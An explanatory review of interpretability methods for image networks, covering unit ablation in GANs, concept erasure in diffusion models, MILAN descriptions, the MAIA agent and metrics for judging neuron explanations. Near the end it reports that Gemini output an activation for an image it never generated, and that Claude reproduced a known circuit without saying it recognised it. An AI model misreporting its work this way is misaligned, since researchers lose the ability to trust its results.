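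The most practical result concerned visible distortions in the images. A person could pick out 20 units associated with distortions in about ten minutes by looking at the ten images that activated each unit most. Bau and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), on which a lower score is better, to measure the effect of removing these units. An image classifier converts every picture into a list of numbers, and the FID measures how much the lists for generated images differ from those for real photographs, in both their averages and their spread.

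Removing the 20 faulty units reduced the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired image more realistic than the original in 72.4% of comparisons. But the test images all activated the faulty units strongly, so the improvement on a typical image would be smaller.

Some objects were easier to remove than others. In conference rooms, removing 20 units erased most people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned that some objects are optional and others, such as chairs in a conference room, are not. A simpler explanation may be that some objects have more than 20 units. The dining room generator had 31 units for tables and their parts, and the living room generator had 65 for sofas.

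The effect of switching on the same 20 door units depended on the surroundings. On buildings, they produced doors that varied in size, style and angle to suit the building, most easily where there was already a window. They produced no doors in the sky or on a tree. The researchers followed the change through later layers and found that it had a larger effect on buildings than near trees and sky.

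For the PNAS paper, the group repeated the experiment on a generator of church images, choosing units by IoU. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed intact, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The generator had apparently computed more of the building than the finished picture showed. The researchers also built a painting program in which a brush stroke switches on the 20 units for a chosen object, such as a dome.

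### What the interventions leave open

Almost half of the tree pixels remained, so the generator must also produce trees in other ways. Similarly, the highest activation of one unit in a kitchen generator predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window, yet the generator often produced large windows without activating that unit. The strongest effects in both classifiers and generators come from sets of about 20 units, only 4% of a layer of 512, rather than from single units.

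The generator experiments also lack the rotation control from the 2018 reply. Bau and colleagues compared their chosen units with random units but not with other directions. A well-chosen direction might remove trees more completely or with fewer side effects.

Forcing a unit to zero also has a more general problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes an alternative, which is to replace the activation with the constant that harms performance least. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours using the unit's activation on some other input, because that value occurs naturally.

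This objection is fairly weak for a single unit in an image classifier. Many such units output zero whenever their pattern is absent, and Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their average. The objection is stronger when a researcher changes many units at once, because values that are normal for each unit separately may never occur together.

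Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of two units whose activations for a class always lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that for a normal range of almost any shape, such mixing eventually produces points outside it. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs don't use.

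The tree experiment is reasonably convincing, because the altered images still looked realistic. The failure to put doors in the sky is harder to interpret. According to the PNAS paper, the generator has learned a structure that prevents nonsensical combinations. But the later layers may also fail to respond to door activations surrounded by sky activations because they hardly ever received that combination in training. Bau and colleagues listed the reason for the failure among the questions they could not answer.

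### The same tests on newer image generators

Most image generators today are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it, usually guided by a written prompt. Removing units from them has given mixed results. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026), zeroing 23 neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.5 removed Van Gogh's style but also affected unrelated concepts. Zeroing all 14 neurons identified for dogs did not stop the model from drawing dogs.

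Shared units may explain the side effects. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares the sets of units that respond to 40 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For some pairs of concepts from different categories, the IoU reached 0.71. Two sets of equal size with that score share 83% of their units. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) likewise attributes the loss of image quality when researchers try to remove a concept to polysemantic neurons. Unnatural activations could also contribute.

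A few channels can be essential without representing any particular concept. In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) studied recent models including FLUX and Qwen-Image. Setting the channels with the largest average activations to zero ruined the images, while removing equally many of the weakest channels had little effect. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because zeroing a large activation changes the network far more than zeroing a small one. A second experiment avoided that problem by copying the strong channels from one image's generation into another's, which moved the second image towards the first image's prompt. Unlike a unit for trees, these channels marked out the main subject across 1,600 varied prompts.

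Larger components can have specific effects too. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), blocking one attention head's access to words such as "below" reduced the share of correctly arranged objects from 67% to 33%. Blocking other heads had almost no effect.

Bau's group has moved from units to learned features here too. He is a co-author of the 2025 version of *One-Step is Enough* (2024), which applies sparse autoencoders to the image generator SDXL Turbo. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, used autoencoders from that project to repeat removal and insertion for 20 kinds of object, using at most 64 features for each.

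With automatically chosen settings, removal worked in 67.6% of images, and a classifier still recognised the other objects 99.0% of the time. Tuning the strength raised these figures to 82.7% and 99.5%. The tuned version pushes features in the opposite direction instead of just switching them off, which may take the network further from its normal state. For insertion, Baker measured how much the classifier's score for the new object changed compared with its scores for the others. The ratio was between 1.6 and 2.6, depending on the strength, but a higher score does not guarantee that the object is visible.

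Baker did not run the same tests on single units, so the results can't show whether the autoencoder improved on them. He also says that networks may be less polysemantic than people assume, which might make autoencoders unnecessary.

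## Describing units in sentences: MILAN and the MAIA agent

Network Dissection can describe a unit only with labels already in its image set. One unit in a scene network responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone, so the label "grass" would be misleading. Compositional Explanations, a 2020 method by Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas, joins labels with logical operators such as "and" and "or", but the labels still come from a fixed list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which describes units in ordinary phrases instead.

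### How MILAN chooses a description

MILAN starts from a unit's exemplar set, the 15 images that activate it most, with the most active regions highlighted. Hernandez and colleagues collected exemplar sets for about 20,000 units in seven networks, including classifiers and generators. For each set, three crowd workers described what the highlighted regions had in common, which gave 60,000 descriptions. The researchers then trained a captioning model on these descriptions to estimate *p*(*d* | *E*), the probability that a person would describe the exemplar set *E* as *d*.

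The most probable description is often too generic. For example, people described one AlexNet unit as responding to text, when it responded specifically to text on screens. MILAN therefore uses a second model, trained only on the wording of the descriptions, to estimate *p*(*d*), the probability that a person would use the description for any unit at all. The score is

log *p*(*d* | *E*) − 0.2 log *p*(*d*)

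The second term favours descriptions that people rarely use. Suppose that for one unit, "text" has a probability of 0.10 and "text on screens" 0.08, while across all units the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.0005. With natural logarithms, "text" scores −2.30 + 0.60 = −1.70 and "text on screens" scores −2.53 + 1.52 = −1.01, so MILAN chooses "text on screens". In general, a description that is 100 times rarer scores higher if it is at least 40% as probable for the unit's images.

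With a weight of 1 instead of 0.2, the score would be the standard pointwise mutual information, but it would penalise common words such as "the" so heavily that the descriptions would no longer read naturally. MILAN also applies the score only to a shortlist of up to 50 descriptions that the captioning model rates as probable.

### How well the descriptions match people's

Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's output with human descriptions using BERTScore. This measure uses a language model to represent each word's meaning in context as a list of numbers, then matches each word with the most similar word in the other description. Two descriptions can therefore score well without sharing any words, and identical ones score 1.

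On an ImageNet-trained AlexNet left out of MILAN's training data, MILAN scored 0.38, Network Dissection 0.24 and Compositional Explanations 0.01. Compositional Explanations did worst partly because it used a smaller vocabulary and tended to produce complicated formulas. MILAN's captioning model alone scored 0.34, so most of MILAN's advantage came from learning to write captions rather than from its preference for rare ones.

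The comparison favours MILAN because it was trained on the same kind of crowd-written phrases used as the standard, whereas Network Dissection outputs a single label. Hernandez and colleagues call the test a sanity check, not direct evidence that the descriptions are reliable.

MILAN makes several kinds of mistake. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, gave vague answers such as "similar color patterns", and sometimes described the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. One polysemantic unit responded to dog faces and cupcakes, and MILAN left out the cupcakes.

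Units like this one may matter less to the network. Hernandez and colleagues described every unit in a ResNet-18 classifier, then removed units in an order based on the wording of those descriptions. Removing units whose descriptions contained very dissimilar words did much less damage than removing random units, while removing units described with many adjectives did more. However, descriptions with dissimilar words were most common in late layers and those with many adjectives in early ones, so the result may partly reflect differences between layers.

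### Finding faces and removing text

Free-form descriptions let a researcher search a network for units related to any topic. Some engineers blur the faces in training photographs to protect privacy, and Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to check whether the resulting networks still had face units. They searched the descriptions for words such as "face" and "nose", then inspected each matching unit by hand to remove false matches. They found 213 face units in ordinary networks and 142 in the same architectures trained on blurred faces. Some of the 142 responded mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces. The true numbers may be higher, because the search would miss face units that MILAN had described in other words.

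In another experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 to recognize ten kinds of object, with the correct name printed in the corner of half the training pictures. It was 69.9% accurate on test pictures without text, but 58.8% accurate on those with a randomly chosen name, which was usually wrong. MILAN's descriptions identified 300 of the 1,024 units examined as text units. Deleting just 13 of these, starting with those that mattered least on ordinary pictures, raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points. Deleting units in the same order but ignoring their descriptions raised it by less than one point, so the descriptions helped identify which units to delete.

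The 4.9-point gain is slightly inflated, because the researchers used misleading pictures to decide when to stop deleting units. When they made that decision without those pictures, the gain was 3.1 points. In either case the network recovered less than half of the accuracy it had lost, although nearly a third of its units responded to text.

### Why the strongest images can mislead

MILAN describes a unit using only its top 15 images. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed that relying on top examples can be misleading. A neuron in the language model BERT could seem to represent one simple concept based on its top sentences in one collection of text, and a different concept based on those in another. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that MILAN has this weakness.

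The images that activate a unit most can mislead in at least three ways. They may share several features, only one of which activates the unit. They may leave out a second concept that activates it slightly less. The unit may also fail to respond to many other images of the same concept, as Fong and Vedaldi found for dogs. A researcher can check for all three by testing the unit on new images, but doing so by hand for thousands of units would take too long.

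### An agent that runs experiments

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, automated this work with MAIA. It is built on GPT-4V, a language model from OpenAI that can also interpret images. The model receives a question about a unit and a set of tools, and it answers by writing and running short Python programs. It can:

- retrieve the 15 ImageNet images that activate the unit most
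- generate new images from a written prompt
- edit an image, for instance by replacing a dog with a lion
- measure the unit's activation on any of these images and highlight the active regions
- ask a separate copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing about the earlier experiments, to describe what the images show

After each experiment, the model revises its list of hypotheses and writes the next program. It stops when it has enough evidence for one description, or for several if the unit responds to several concepts.

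*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), describes this process for one unit. The images that activated the unit most showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. MAIA listed facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible explanations, then generated and edited images to test each one. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the unit's activation, which suggested that the unit was responding to the tie.

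The bow tie experiment handles the first problem well, because an edit can separate features that usually appear together, but it helps less with the other two. MAIA's instructions are to find the concepts that "maximally activate" a unit, and to update its hypotheses only when activations are higher than in earlier experiments. It therefore has little reason to study weaker responses or images that should activate the unit but don't. Rott Shaham and colleagues note that the descriptions cover only strong activations and don't give people enough information to predict the rest of a unit's range.

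MAIA's edits also change the input rather than the unit. They can show what causes a unit to activate, but measuring how the unit affects the network's output still requires ablation.

### Tests on real and artificial units

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units from each of three networks: ResNet-152; the image encoder of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions; and DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. Eight interpretability researchers used MAIA's tools to describe a quarter of the units. They typically needed seven rounds of experiments per unit, and up to 39 for difficult ones.

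Nobody knows the correct description of a real unit, so the researchers tested whether each description predicted the unit's activations on new images. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated images. Another copy of GPT-4 read the prompts from all methods together and picked the seven that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it least. The researchers then generated images from the selected prompts and measured the unit's activation.

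Images chosen to fit MAIA's descriptions produced higher average activations than those chosen to fit MILAN's in all three networks. But CLIP-Dissect, an earlier automatic method that runs no experiments, did about as well as MAIA in two of them. In ResNet-152, the difference in activation between the best- and worst-fitting images was 2.23 for CLIP-Dissect and 2.17 for MAIA. MAIA was clearly better only in DINO, where the average activation on the best-fitting images was 1.93, compared with 0.44 for CLIP-Dissect.

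Crowd workers also used the descriptions to predict which group of photographs activated a unit strongly. They read one description and chose from four groups. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

Rott Shaham and colleagues say MAIA is often on par with human experts. That fits some of the activation results, but in this test the experts' descriptions were more useful for every network.

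To create a test with known answers, the researchers built 85 artificial units, an approach they had used in the FIND benchmark. Each unit is an object detector that highlights whatever matches a chosen phrase, such as "stripes". Some units respond to either of two concepts, such as trucks or trains. Others respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

Crowd workers judged which of two descriptions was closer to the true one. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the human experts' 53% of the time. The synthetic units are probably easier to describe than real ones, because they respond only to simple concepts that an object detector can find. A preferred description may also be wrong, since the workers only chose the closer of the two.

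### Uses and admitted failures

MAIA's experiments were most clearly useful for removing a classifier's reliance on a misleading clue. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of four dog breeds, each associated with a particular background. When they changed the backgrounds, accuracy was 73.1%. They selected the 50 most informative units in the last layer, and MAIA tested whether each one responded to a single breed regardless of background.

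MAIA kept 22 of the 50 units, and a new classifier that used only those was 83.7% accurate. Using all 50 gave 77.9%, and using 23 units chosen by their MILAN descriptions gave 78.6%. Experiments help here because a unit's top images may all show the same breed on the same background. MAIA chose its units without any pictures in which breed and background were unrelated. With a small set of such pictures, an ordinary statistical method also chose 22 units and reached 86.5%.

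MAIA can also study a classifier's output for a whole class. According to MIT CSAIL, MAIA found that one classifier was likely to misclassify black labradors.

Some of MAIA's failures come from the image tools, which may change the wrong object or draw a flag when the prompt asks for a flagpole without one. Others come from the model's reasoning. In one case, MAIA generated an underwater image that activated a unit more than any of the top photographs, then gave a description specific to that image without testing others. The instruction to look for higher activations may encourage this mistake. Rott Shaham and colleagues say people still need to supervise MAIA to catch confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from too few images.

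Results also depend on the underlying model. When the researchers replaced GPT-4V with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the new model requested a picture of a dog, then output an activation for a picture of a cat that it had never generated. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with the newer GPT-4o but found that three open models could not run it properly, partly because they failed to write working code.

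### Which scores can detect a bad description?

The comparisons above depend on the reliability of the scores they use. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scores and found that most could not reliably detect when a description was too broad or too narrow.

They give the example of a unit that is active for pictures of two dogs and a cat but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo, so the correct description is "pet". One common score, which they call recall, is the share of active images that fit the description. It gives "animal" the maximum score of 1, the same as "pet". Another, precision, is the share of images fitting the description that activate the unit, and it gives "dog" a 1 as well. IoU gives 1 only to "pet", with 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

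To test this more generally, Oikarinen and colleagues took the correct concept labels for many units and either deleted half of them at random or added random ones until there were twice as many. A good score should fall in both cases. IoU fell for about 94% of units after the deletions and for 99.8% after the additions. IoU passed the test, as did correlation, cosine similarity and two other scores.

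Recall, precision, accuracy and the area under the ROC curve (a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups) all failed. Most failures occurred because units are active on few images, and a score dominated by the many images where a unit is inactive barely changes when the labels change.

In a second test, on units whose function was already known, they measured how well each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. IoU reached 0.81 out of 1, behind correlation at 0.88. IoU depends only on whether an activation exceeds a threshold, which discards its strength.

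These results support Network Dissection's choice of IoU but not the way Bau and colleagues had people check its labels. The raters saw only highly active regions, so the check roughly measured recall and could not detect labels that were too broad.

MAIA's main test has the opposite weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues class it as a close variant of the difference in average activation between images with and without the concept. That difference score fell for only about 60% of units after the deletions. If a unit responds to all cats, the description "black cats" could score as well as "cats". Pooling the prompts from all methods helps somewhat, but only if another method found the broader concept and its prompts include cats of other colours.

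Oikarinen and colleagues also criticise evaluating descriptions by comparing them with human ones, as MILAN does. Such comparisons assume that each unit has one correct description, which is doubtful for polysemantic units and for patterns that are hard to put into words. A score should at least pass the tests they propose, but it may still be unreliable if it does.

### Agents since MAIA

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) added a check to MAIA's approach. Their agent, SAIA, looks for features, such as a background, that an image model as a whole relies on. After reaching a conclusion, it generates new images with and without the feature. If the model's scores for the two groups differ too little, SAIA looks for the reason and starts another round of experiments.

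Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial models with known dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives a lower score when there is no beach. For strong dependencies, a language model judged SAIA's answers closer to the truth than those of each rival method about 60% of the time. The rivals included agents like MAIA. SAIA also found that CLIP uses classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, uses crosswalks to recognise pedestrians.

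Ten further models each depended on two features. SAIA found both features in four of the five models that needed both, but in only one of the five where either was enough. An agent like MAIA did not find both in any of the ten. The models where either feature was enough resemble a polysemantic unit. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA tends to stop once it has found one explanation, so it could miss the cupcakes much as MILAN did.

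Other researchers have used automatic descriptions for more than the units of image models. Schwettmann co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that released descriptions of every neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B in 2024. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent, limited to 25 rounds, to label sparse autoencoder features in image models. The agent needs only a way to measure activation, so it can study a direction as easily as a single unit. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* describes a system that tests competing explanations of language-model features with specially written prompts, and reports that this produces better explanations than a single attempt.

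It is harder to tell whether an agent has discovered something or remembered it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that Claude, the model behind one agent, could list the parts of a well-known language-model circuit and what each part does without running any experiments. During the analysis, it did not mention that it recognised the circuit. An agent that reproduces published findings may therefore have learned them in training.

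To avoid this problem, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small artificial circuits with known functions. An agent observed each component, proposed a role for it, and then changed its activations to test the proposal. With the best of four underlying models, the agent identified the overall task of 83% of the circuits.

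The models' hypotheses usually followed from their observations, but their tests were less dependable. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without errors. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without telling it what procedure to follow. It identified the task as often as their own agent on the same circuits, but it changed the network to test its explanation in only 15 cases. In four others, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.
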